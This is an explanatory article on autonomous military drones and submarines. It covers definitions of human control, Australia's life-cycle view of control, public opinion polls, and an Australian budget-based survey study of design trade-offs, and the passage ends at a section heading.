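# How the public weighs human control against reliability in autonomous military drones and submarines

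## Autonomous military systems, human control and why the public is asked

An autonomous military system is a military machine that can act or decide with little or no human intervention. It may be lethal, like a drone that finds targets and bombs them, or non-lethal, like a submarine that finds sea mines and detonates them. Armed forces that buy either machine have to settle which decisions a person should make. Someone could approve every detonation or bombing, approve only the doubtful ones, or choose the area and type of target in advance and leave the rest to the machine. Oversight costs money that could instead buy better sensors or spare batteries, which make the machine more reliable. In 2023, Australian researchers asked 1,980 members of the public to choose between oversight and reliability for these two machines.

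Militaries already use drones and uncrewed underwater craft in war. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that artificial intelligence picked the drone's final target (Tu.no, 2026, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*). Experts think these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human involved in the decision (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). In the Strait of Hormuz, uncrewed American boats and underwater craft searched for Iranian mines with sonar, and divers could then swim down to attach explosive charges (Stephen N R, 2026, *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*).

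### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is a matter of degree, and a machine can have more of it in one task than in another. Scharre, who helped shape American policy on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon, points out in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* that a machine may steer itself along a route while a person decides where it goes. Scharre thinks selecting and engaging particular targets is the task that deserves most attention. Three common terms describe the human's role in that task.

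A person is "in the loop" when the machine waits for human input before it continues. Scharre's example is a missile that a pilot fires at an aircraft too far away to see. A computer identifies possible targets, mostly from radar. The pilot has no image of them and uses their altitude, speed and electronic identification signals to decide whether to fire. The pilot may be unable to recall the missile after launch, but a person has still chosen which aircraft, or group of aircraft, to attack.

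A person is "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself and the person watches and can intervene. In its wartime mode, the American Patriot missile defence system fires at any incoming threat that fits its settings, with no further action by the operator. The operator can shut it down, but that may come too late, since the first sign of a malfunction can be a shot at the wrong object.

With a person "out of the loop", the machine acts and nobody can intervene. The Israeli Harpy, for example, flies over a wide area, looks for enemy radars and dives into one that meets its criteria. Its users know roughly where it will search but not which radar it will destroy. Scharre notes that the hardware need not differ much from that of an ordinary radar-seeking missile. But the Harpy flies for longer and searches more widely, and its users launch it without a particular target.

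The Harpy also fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon: one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The American military uses nearly the same wording, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but governments have not agreed on an international definition.

A minesweeping submarine could sit anywhere on this spectrum. *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (Schuler, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle near the manual end, which the Royal Navy prepared for a possible mission in Hormuz. Operators direct it remotely to fix a charge to the mine, then set off the charge from a safe distance. A more autonomous craft could itself decide to detonate the charge. On-the-loop supervision is harder under water than in the air because sea water blocks most radio signals,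 so a supervisor may have no quick way to stop a submerged machine.

Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* for dropping terms such as "in the loop", because they suggest a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American policy in 2023, gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to automatic when more missiles or aircraft arrive than a person could track. No human then approves each burst of fire, but a commander has authorised the gun's use and an operator has chosen when to switch modes. Horowitz counts both decisions as human judgement. The objection has some force, because "in the loop" describes a single decision much more clearly than a whole operation.

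### Why a minesweeper counts as a weapon

Australia's Department of Defence defines a weapon as a device designed or intended to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects, in warfare. Under this definition, a submarine that blows up mines is a weapon, even though its purpose is to make the water safer and it may never come near a person.

The classification matters legally because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Under the commentary quoted by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), "methods and means" of warfare include weapons "in the widest sense" and the way armed forces use them. A minesweeping submarine and a bomb-dropping drone would therefore both need legal review.

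Most people would probably not call the submarine a weapon, and the phrase "killer robot" does not fit it. The wider term "autonomous military system" does, but it groups together systems that pose very different dangers. Scharre compares a mine with a toaster. Each has a simple switch and runs with nobody in the loop once it is on, but the mine is far more dangerous.

Battlefields differ in how much harm a wrong decision could do, above all to people nearby, and in how likely a wrong decision is. Horowitz's rule of thumb, that autonomy is easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield, mainly concerns likelihood, because software can tell a warship from its surroundings more easily than it can tell a fighter from a civilian. Deep water may be favourable on both counts, with fewer things to confuse with a target and fewer people to hurt.

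### Meaningful human control

Human control is the ability of people to direct, limit, approve or stop what a system does. According to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, the phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision. The word "meaningful" matters because a person can be formally "in the loop" but have very little influence over the decision, as when an officer has four seconds to approve a strike and sees only a label on a screen.

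*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) sets out further conditions for human control. The person must understand what the system is doing, be able to monitor it as it acts and step in when something goes wrong, and be someone others can hold responsible for the outcome. A person can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a commander may be answerable for a drone whose software nobody on the base understands, while an engineer who understands another drone's software may have no authority to stop it.

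More automation tends to make all of this harder. Jungherr and colleagues explain that people who only watch a machine lose track of the situation and intervene less well, and that time pressure in combat makes this worse. Adding a human to the design therefore does not by itself guarantee a better decision.

How much human control one should want depends on its purpose. If its only purpose were to catch the machine's mistakes, a sufficiently accurate machine would need less of it. In a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that human control should also help establish who is accountable and ensure that a moral agent, rather than an artificial one, makes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. Better sensors do not serve that last purpose, so someone who accepts it could agree that a drone makes fewer errors than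 a pilot and still refuse to let the drone choose whom to kill.

The United States has resisted the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz reports the official objection that it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons, let alone unguided ones, do not meet. American policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it, and that what is appropriate may differ by weapon or situation. This flexibility is useful to commanders, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell when the requirement has not been met.

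### Australia's "system of control"

In 2019, Australia submitted a paper to the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The paper treats control more broadly, as a "system of control" over the whole life of a weapon. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, explains the idea with a soldier's rifle. Before the soldier pulls the trigger, a government has decided to acquire the rifle, testers have checked that it performs as expected, lawyers have confirmed that its performance meets legal standards, instructors have taught the soldier to use it, and commanders have set rules for when and how the soldier may fire. All of them have had some control over the shot.

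*Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2022) lists the nine stages into which the Australian paper divides the process, seven of which come before anyone deploys the weapon. The process starts with law and policy, then moves through design, testing, acceptance and the choice of a weapon for the mission. Limits on the weapon's use come next, followed by further training and certification, then strategic and military controls on force, and finally an evaluation after the action.

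The same range of controls can apply to the submarine and the drone. A single machine could have all of the example controls below.

| When | What people do | Submarine | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Review, test, train and set limits | Officers confine it to a charted stretch of water | Officers confine it to a fixed zone |
| During the action | Approve, monitor or stop | An operator approves each detonation | An operator confirms each target |
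| After the action | Investigate, correct and hold to account | Engineers compare sonar records with what exploded | Investigators study video of the strike |

In the Australian view, human control during the action is one option among several. Sanders, a legal scholar and former Australian Army officer, concludes that a fully autonomous system with the right design and limits could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. The law requires attackers to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and that balance changes with time and place. Sanders argues that programmers or commanders could address this by barring the system in advance from any strike where it cannot assess the balance adequately.

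This works only as far as people can foresee the situation. Suppose a family drives into a zone that was empty when an officer approved a strike there. Control after the action can establish what happened and perhaps prevent a repetition, but it cannot help the family. An operator with a working link might call off the strike, but without a link, the family's safety depends on whether the machine can detect the car and abort. Sanders lists this ability among the things a legal review would have to examine.

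Sanders sees two further weaknesses in the Australian system. It largely describes what a modern military already does, so officials could adopt it without seriously considering the particular problems of autonomy. It also spreads responsibility over so many stages that each participant may assume legal compliance is somebody else's job.

The broad view has nonetheless gained support. The UN group's December 2025 draft (CCW GGE on LAWS, *Rolling Text*, 2025) includes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life cycle, along with realistic testing and training.

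The disagreement over what counts as control also complicates any comparison of control with reliability. On the narrow view the two are separate, so an operator's approval counts as control and a better sensor counts as reliability. On the broad view, testing a drone until it dependably hits the right target is also a way of controlling it. Australia's 2018 statement *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* mentions both when it claims that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility". Someone who turns down an operator and pays for better equipment has rejected one form of control but may still want others.

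### Why ask the public?

One reason to ask the public about autonomous weapons is legal. Under the Martens Clause, civilians and combatants in cases not covered by treaties remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, and Additional Protocol I contains a modern version. Opponents of autonomous weapons invoke it because the main treaties on warfare predate the technology. Austria (2019), in a statement to the UN group, welcomed the chair's focus on international humanitarian law, including the Martens Clause. If the public conscience has legal weight, evidence of public opinion may have some too.

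How much is uncertain, because lawyers disagree over whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or only guides the reading of other rules. It is also unclear whether a poll result counts as a dictate of conscience. "Conscience" suggests a considered moral judgement, and a quick answer to an unfamiliar question may not be one.

The other reason for asking the public is democratic and does not depend on the clause. In a liberal democracy the armed forces use violence on behalf of citizens, so citizens have a claim to a say in how military machines use it. The Australian researchers make this argument, and add that people are more likely to accept systems designed to reflect the values they care about. Australian military doctrine treats public support as something officers must earn. A passage that Devitt and Copeland quote calls ethical leadership the most important factor in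 securing it. The public also has to weigh the political question of whether existing law is enough. The Australian government has argued that existing law makes a specific ban unnecessary for now, but a Senate committee said in 2015 that it was not convinced existing law should be the only safeguard.

One argument against asking the public is that citizens can already leave such questions to the defence department. Devitt and Copeland cite a 2020 survey of more than 2,500 Australians who had low trust in AI systems, but who trusted defence organisations and research institutions more than anyone else to use them. Lack of expertise is also a problem. Jungherr and colleagues observe that most people meet military AI only indirectly and are unlikely to judge particular systems in technical detail, so they fall back on general beliefs about AI, war or machines that kill. That is a good reason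 not to use surveys to settle technical choices, such as which sonar to install, but a weaker reason to ignore what people think about who should approve a bombing. Their answers may still depend a good deal on what they have been told about the machine and on whether they have to give anything up to get the control they want.

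## Opposition in polls, and what a yes-or-no question leaves out

Most polls on autonomous weapons tell respondents little about the machine and do not ask them to give anything up. In nearly all of them, more people oppose the weapons than support them, but the margin varies a great deal with the question, and some respondents give answers that are hard to reconcile.

### The Ipsos polls

The market research company Ipsos has asked about autonomous weapons in more countries than most pollsters have. It ran online polls in January 2017, late 2018 and December 2020, the last two for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants the weapons banned.

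Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019) gives the wording of the 2018 question. Respondents first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons systems. These would be "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", unlike current drones, where humans select the targets. Ipsos then asked how people felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war".

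Of 18,795 adults in 26 countries, 61% opposed the weapons, 22% supported them and 17% were not sure. Support was highest in India, at 50%, and opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78%. Israelis split evenly, with 41% on each side. In Australia 59% were opposed, 15% were in support and about a quarter took neither side. In Japan 38% were undecided, fewer than half opposed the weapons and only 14% supported them.

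The country figures need careful reading because Ipsos interviewed nobody over 64, and its samples in ten countries leaned towards richer people with internet access. Those ten include India and Turkey, the countries with the two most extreme results.

The 2017 poll had found 56% opposed, 24% not opposed and 19% unsure. Human Rights Watch, the advocacy organisation that coordinated the campaign, took the rise to 61% as a sign that public sentiment was "hardening". The three countries new to the 2018 poll do not explain the rise, since opposition in them also averaged 61%. But Ipsos had slightly revised its question between the polls, and some national changes look too large to be a real shift in opinion in under two years. Opposition rose by 24 percentage points in China and fell by 10 in Russia. American support dropped from 34% in Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous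 Weapons* to 24%.

When Ipsos repeated the 2018 question in December 2020, the overall result hardly changed. Human Rights Watch reported that 62% of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries were opposed, 21% supportive and 17% unsure. Because opinion was stable when the wording stayed the same, the revised question is a plausible cause of at least part of the earlier "hardening".

Ipsos also gave opponents a list of concerns, from which they could choose several. The results for 2018 and 2020 were close:

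| Concern, among those opposed | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill" | 66% | 66% |
| They would be unaccountable | 54% | 53% |
| They would be subject to technical failures | 45% | 42% |

Two-thirds of the 61% who were opposed in 2018 is about 40% of everyone polled, which is a large group but not a majority, and some of them had other objections too. Among Australian opponents, 68% chose the moral line, 65% chose accountability and 65% chose technical failures, which means many of them chose at least two of these reasons. The poll cannot show how many of them would still object to a weapon that rarely failed.

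### American polls in 2025 and 2026

More recent polling is mostly American. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% if another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). But "AI-enabled" also covers weapons that a person still aims and fires.

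A public dispute then led to a burst of polls. In late February 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the AI company Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader use of its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let the military use the models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. By early March, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

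Some pollsters asked who should decide how the military uses a company's technology. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), 47% of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. After Data for Progress (2026) gave 1,251 likely voters an argument from each side, 53% disagreed and 39% agreed that the government should be able to compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access for military operations. Neither result measures support for human control, because someone could want a human to approve every strike and still think that elected officials, rather than a company, should impose the rule.

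Four other polls asked about the weapons or the human role more directly:

- Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) covered 1,976 adults on 25 February, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) covered 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March. Morning Consult also ran this one, for a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI.
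- Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,397 adults, by telephone, from 19 to 23 March.
- Fox News (2026) covered 1,001 registered voters from 20 to 23 March.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets | 51% oppose, 36% support |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Whether it should "ever" be acceptable for AI weapons to choose by themselves to kill someone in war | 57% disagree, 29% agree |
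| Fox News | Comfort with the US military using weapons that select and engage targets with "limited or no direct human control" | 63% not comfortable, 37% comfortable |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Support or oppose requiring a human operator to approve lethal force | 72% support, 13% oppose |
| Morning Consult | Whether a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force | 79% say yes |
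| Fox News | Whether a human or AI alone should make the final decision on a strike that could kill people | 93% human, 7% AI |

Majorities of 51% to 63% opposed the weapons when polls asked about them, but larger majorities, of 72% to 93%, favoured a human role when asked about that. Part of the gap must come from the wording, because it also appears within single polls that asked the same people both kinds of question.

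The clearest case is the Fox News poll, in which 37% of voters were comfortable with autonomous weapons but only 7% would let AI alone make the final decision on a lethal strike. At least 30% were therefore comfortable with the weapons and also wanted a human to decide. Those two answers can be consistent. "Limited" control is still some control, and a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has arguably made the final decision to strike. Some voters may also have been thinking of weapons that shoot down missiles rather than kill people. The poll doesn't show how many voters held each of these quite different positions.

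Americans for Responsible Innovation found a similar mismatch. In its poll, 29% agreed that AI weapons should sometimes decide alone, but only 13% opposed a rule that would prevent it. The word "ever" in the question about deciding alone may have prompted some people to think of an exceptional case. That question was also badly designed, since it called for a yes or no but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

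In Morning Consult's February poll, 49% of respondents wanted research on AI-controlled weapons without deployment, 21% wanted to develop and deploy them, and 13% opposed even researching them. A yes-or-no question about "developing AI weapons" would have forced the 49% to pick a side, and it is not obvious which. Three-quarters of respondents also said that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, but this does not show what they would want if AI became more reliable.

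Most of these opinions were probably not very settled, since 56% of respondents in the same poll had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute. Differences between age groups have also varied between polls. In the 2017 Ipsos poll, 41% of Americans under 35 supported autonomous weapons, compared with 28% of those aged 50 to 64. In Quinnipiac's poll, the youngest adults were the most opposed to AI selecting targets (69%), while more baby boomers supported it than opposed it. The polls asked different questions, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal, but it is a reason not to assume that any one poll's results will last.

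### Carpenter and Horowitz on how to ask

In 2013, the American political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans, through the polling company YouGov, how they felt about autonomous weapons. About 55% were opposed, most of them strongly, while 26% were in favour and 18% were not sure. Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Many of those who were unsure had serious doubts and preferred caution until they knew more. Supporters most often mentioned protecting American troops.

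Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested whether this opposition would hold when people were given reasons to support the weapons. Among respondents who answered a version of Carpenter's question with no added information, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Support was higher among those who first read scenarios in which the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the "public conscience" in the Martens Clause.

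Carpenter objected that Horowitz had primed respondents with the weapons' benefits but not their drawbacks. No scenario mentioned civilian deaths, malfunctions or a greater risk of war, although people in the 2013 survey had raised such fears unprompted. Scenarios describing the weapons slaughtering civilians would presumably have increased opposition, but few people would have taken the result as the public's true opinion. Carpenter also argued that the experiment did not measure conscience, because the scenarios prompted people to think about what would be useful rather than what they thought was right.

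Horowitz replied that a bare question has problems of its own. It mixes people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons, so a pacifist who opposes all weapons is counted as an opponent of autonomous ones. Many respondents also know so little about the subject that they may have no real opinion. They would form one while hearing politicians and campaigners argue, and an experiment can imitate some of that argument. Horowitz pointed out that some respondents had read that the weapons were *not* more effective than others, but conceded that no scenario made the weapons definitely worse. Horowitz explained that Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed, so the interesting test was whether anything could move them toward support.

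Carpenter's survey and Horowitz's experiment largely measured different things. Carpenter's survey is good evidence that Americans who hear no argument for or against the weapons are more likely to oppose than to support them. Horowitz's baseline supports this, although it came from a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit, rather than a cross-section of the country). Horowitz's experiment is good evidence that opposition falls when the weapons have clear military advantages. It does not show what people would think after hearing both sides, because respondents heard only one. Carpenter's objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat the higher support as the public's considered view, but it does not undermine the finding that some people's opposition is conditional.

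Horowitz is also right that polls mix views on autonomy with views on weapons, but the 2016 experiment did not solve this problem. To isolate the effect of autonomy, researchers would have to compare an autonomous weapon with an otherwise identical one under human control.

In two later surveys, reported in *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) asked 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about four autonomous technologies. Respondents rated their support from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive).

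| Autonomous technology | Average support, 2018 | Average support, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

Weapons came last both times. Cyber defence did about as well as surgery, so respondents do not seem to have objected to every military use of autonomy. But cyber defence is used to protect and does not usually kill anyone, so the comparison does not show whether they disliked the weapons' autonomy or the weapons themselves. The 2020 average for weapons rose from 2.03 to 2.31 when the question specified a mission highly important to national security. That fits Horowitz's earlier finding that military need makes people more accepting.

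Experiments that vary the scenario are still fairly uncommon. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys and about 12% on survey experiments.

### Loaded terms, free choices and unspecified machines

Three faults of the usual poll question would remain even with a perfect sample.

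Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public*, argue that survey questions about robots can bias moral judgements by provoking an emotion that influences the answer or by presenting the machine as if it were human. "Killer robot" probably does both, since "killer" suggests a murderer and "robot" suggests something with arms and legs. Ipsos avoided the phrase in its 2018 question, but the words "lethal" and "moral implications" may have had a similar, milder effect.

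It is hard to say how much this matters. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys on AI in general and found that wording changed the numbers, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% of respondents took it and only 9% gave a positive one. The weapons polls look similar. Loaded wording could easily explain a ten-point difference between two of them, but it is unlikely to explain why opponents outnumber supporters in nearly all of them.

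People asked whether a human should approve each strike can say yes without giving anything up. In practice, an operator needs a salary, training and a radio link that the enemy may jam, and waiting for approval may let a target escape. Quinnipiac's poll asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both a human and the AI to read them, and 3% wanted the AI alone. The question did not mention a higher bill or a longer wait for the combined reading, so we can't tell how many of the 81% would have accepted either.

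"Hypothetical bias" is economists' term for the gap between what people say they would choose and what they do choose when the consequences are real. Suppose a pollster asks residents whether they would pay $50 a year to protect a local wetland, and 70% say yes. If the council then sends out a voluntary bill and only 30% pay it, the poll overstated willingness to pay by 40 percentage points. Similarly, a voter might insist on human approval of every strike and later oppose the spending it would require.

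Nobody can run the equivalent check on weapons, because members of the public don't buy them. The nearest evidence is about cars. Horowitz and Kahn's team cite a 2014 study in which general support for fully autonomous cars was much higher than willingness to buy one. In their own 2020 survey, support for autonomous vehicles averaged 2.41 and willingness to ride in one averaged 2.19. These comparisons are only suggestive, since stated willingness to buy or ride is also hypothetical. Giving respondents a fixed budget solves part of the problem, because they have to give up one feature to get another, but hypothetical bias remains because the money is imaginary.

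A poll question may not specify a machine. The Fox News description, for example, fits both the Patriot missile defence system and the radar-hunting Harpy, and could also fit a drone that looks for people in a town. One respondent might picture the Patriot and say "comfortable", while another pictures the drone and says "not comfortable", even though they would agree about both machines if someone described them.

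When a poll question describes a particular machine, the answers apply mainly to that machine. Millar and Moon accept that such questions are useful for judging a particular application, but warn that they can bias a survey meant to settle whether autonomous weapons are permissible in general. A pollster who asked only about a missile-defence gun would probably find more support than one who asked only about the drone over the town, and neither would have measured opinion on autonomous weapons as a whole.

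The Australian results may partly reflect this. In 2018, Ipsos found 15% of Australians in support and 59% opposed. The 2023 study, whose participants considered a particular submarine and drone, found 54% in support and 33% opposed. The two surveys also differed in sample, wording and year, so the description of the machines can't be assumed to explain the whole difference.

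## Choosing under a budget: how the Australian study was built

Unlike most pollsters, the Australian researchers described particular machines and gave participants a limited budget for improving them. *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) combined value sensitive design, an approach from engineering ethics, with participatory value evaluation (PVE), a survey method from economics.

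### Value sensitive design

In value sensitive design, designers treat people's values as requirements from the start. A "value" is something that a person or group considers important in life. The researchers Friedman and Kahn began developing the approach in the 1990s.

Designers go back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical work. UNSW Canberra, where Boshuijzen-van Burken led the project, uses the example of an electric car. Designers who thought only of the driver would make the car as quiet as possible. In the conceptual work, designers would consider who else the car affects, such as pedestrians and cyclists. In the empirical work, they would ask those people what they need, and learn that blind pedestrians listen for traffic. In the technical work, they would look for a feature that meets this need, such as an artificial sound, which some countries now require.

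Value sensitive design does not specify how designers should find out what people value, or what to do when values conflict. In *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues (2023) used interviews and a group discussion to collect values for the military machines. They chose participatory value evaluation (PVE) to see how the wider public would trade those values against each other.

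### Participatory value evaluation

PVE began as an alternative to cost-benefit analysis, the standard way to appraise large public projects. Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on a project's effects by estimating what individuals would pay for them out of their own income. Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2019), in *An introduction to Participatory Value Evaluation*, object that people may want different things as citizens than as shoppers. Californians, for example, voted overwhelmingly to prohibit battery-farmed eggs, even though those were the eggs they bought most at the time. Willingness to pay also gives more weight to people with higher incomes. In a PVE, participants instead take the place of a government with a limited budget and recommend how to spend it.

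The first PVE was about flood protection along the Waal, a Dutch river. Participants had a budget of 700 million euros. At each of four places, they chose between only strengthening the dikes and a more expensive plan that also gave the river room to flood safely. They could spend anything left over on six other projects. Of the 2,900 people who took part, about a fifth delegated their choice, for instance to an expert. Among the rest, a majority chose the more expensive plan at all four places, mainly for the sake of recreation and wildlife. This surprised Mouter and colleagues because those effects usually count for little in Dutch cost-benefit analyses.

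The limit can be something other than money. *Public participation in crisis policymaking* describes how 30,000 Dutch citizens advised their government on which COVID-19 restrictions to relax. Boxebeld, Mouter and van Exel (2023) explain in *Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE)* that participants could choose any combination that added no more than 50% to the pressure on the healthcare system.

The Australian study was the first to apply PVE to military technology, and participants chose features of a machine rather than public policies. Researchers using PVE normally vary the costs and effects of the options at random between participants to estimate how much each one matters. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report no such variation, so their study seems to have omitted this step. Its results can therefore show what people chose at one set of costs, but not how many more would have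 chosen human control if it had used less of the budget.

### How the researchers chose the machines and features

The researchers first invited 18 people to interviews and spoke to seven, who came from industry, universities and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). They then held a two-hour online discussion with 17 people, including five engineers, four lawyers and three ethicists. Participants typed their ideas under the name of a fruit or animal, so that rank and confidence would matter less than in an ordinary meeting.

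The group listed threats to Australia and suggested autonomous systems that could reduce them. It then named 51 values, matched values to particular systems and turned those values into design requirements. Most of this work concerned a drone that plants trees, a drone that drops bombs and a vessel that clears mines. The researchers kept the two military systems, partly because one is offensive and the other defensive.

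Several of the group's suggestions are recognisable in the final survey. For the bombing drone, members proposed contacting a human before an attack, releasing videos for outside review and limiting where and how it could be used. For the mine vessel, they wanted a human in the loop and "heaps of sensors". The researchers devised other features themselves. They had also given the group a sample list of values from existing literature, so familiar principles such as accountability and control were likely to come up.

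The study left out some important people. Former members of the military took part, but serving members of the Australian Defence Force did not, because including them would have complicated ethics approval. The researchers excluded everyone outside Australia for the same reason, although they had identified citizens of hostile nations as people the machines might affect.

### The two menus

Before designing anything, participants answered questions about defence, including whether they would support a son or daughter joining the armed forces. They also gave their opinion on developing autonomous technologies that can detect and strike a target. They could support it, oppose it unless the machines were better at the task than humans, oppose it even if the machines were better, or say they did not know. Ipsos' question had not separated these two kinds of opposition.

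Participants first had to improve the minesweeping submarine. By default, it could detonate a mine by itself if it had identified it with 99% confidence. Participants could add to this design with four sliders, each with four positions. The leftmost position added nothing.

| Slider | Value it served | What moving it to the right did |
|---|---|---|
| Human-assisted decision making | Human control | From full autonomy to requiring permission below 99% certainty, then always requiring permission, then requiring permission and hourly monitoring |
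| Sonar sensors | Sensitivity | Added sensors |
| Australian supply chain | Self-sustainability | Raised the share of parts from Australia and its allies, up to 60% |
| Batteries | Reliability | Added batteries |

The researchers used the word "reliability" only for the batteries, not for the sensors.

The second task was to improve the drone. By default it found and struck targets by itself, and participants read that it had hit the intended target in 98% of cases. They could take or leave each of seven features:

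- additional battery power
- video recordings of bombings
- human-assisted decision making
- a geographical restriction
- a swarm mode, in which several drones work together
- an adapter clasp for spreading seeds
- an emergency communication system

The seed clasp looks out of place on a bomber and may be left over from the group's interest in tree-planting drones and multipurpose machines.

In both tasks, participants could click a symbol beside each feature to read a short explanation with possible advantages and disadvantages. The submarine screen also named the value behind each slider, but the drone screen showed only the features, so participants who did not click had to work out for themselves what each was good for.

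The study counted only human-assisted decision making as "human control". Under Australia's broader view of control, the geographical restriction and the video recordings would also count, so a participant who did not choose the operator may still have chosen some control. Participants worried about the drone's 2% error rate could choose an operator, a restriction or a recording, but no feature directly improved its target recognition beyond 98% accuracy.

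### What the budget did

The researchers set a cost for every feature with the help of experts on autonomous systems. A meter on the screen turned from green to orange as spending approached the limit, and to red above it. Nobody could submit an over-budget design. The budget covered at most about 25% of what was on offer.

An example with invented prices shows how to read the choices. Suppose the drone's seven features cost $40 million altogether and the budget is $10 million. Extra batteries cost $5 million, human-assisted decision making costs $6 million and video recordings cost $3 million. One participant, Anna, cares most about batteries and almost as much about having a human involved. Buying both would cost $11 million, so she buys the batteries and spends $3 million of the remaining $5 million on video, even though she values it less than human involvement.

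The data would record that neither Anna nor Ben chose human-assisted decision making, even though Anna wanted it and Ben thinks that human operators only get in the way. If it had cost $5 million instead of $6 million, Anna would have bought both of her favourite features, and Ben's design would not have changed. Leaving out a feature therefore does not mean rejecting it, and buying one does not prove that it was a high priority, since Anna chose video because it was affordable.

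This makes the written explanations important. Participants had to say why they made their choices, and Anna and Ben would presumably have given very different reasons.

### Participants, coding and funding

Between 13 March and 22 May 2023, 1,980 people completed the survey. The researchers recruited them through the online panel company Dynata and aimed to match the Australian population in age, gender and education. To correct the remaining mismatches, they divided participants into 42 strata by gender (two groups), age (seven) and education (three), and weighted each stratum by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If a stratum made up 4% of Australians but only 2% of the sample, each of its members would count twice. This weighting cannot correct for other differences, such as any extra enthusiasm for technology among people who join online panels.

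Two researchers independently read the explanations of the first 300 participants and labelled the values and concerns they found, without a fixed list. Most of their labels were the same or similar. After discussing the rest, they agreed on a single codebook and used it to code the explanations of 700 participants. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe some reasons as "frequently" mentioned but do not say how many people gave them, so it is hard to judge how common any one reason was.

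The Australian government paid for the research through Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre. Nothing in the published design shows that the funder influenced the results, though a defence funder might prefer to hear that the public accepts autonomous machines. One participant suspected the opposite bias and accused the researchers of trying to show "that people don't want autonomous drones".

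Three of the six researchers also had ties to Populytics, a company that sells PVE surveys. Two worked there, and Boxebeld and colleagues disclose that a third, Mouter, owns shares in it. This is a reason to look for independent assessments of PVE, but it gives the team no obvious stake in whether people prefer operators or batteries.

### Sorting participants into clusters

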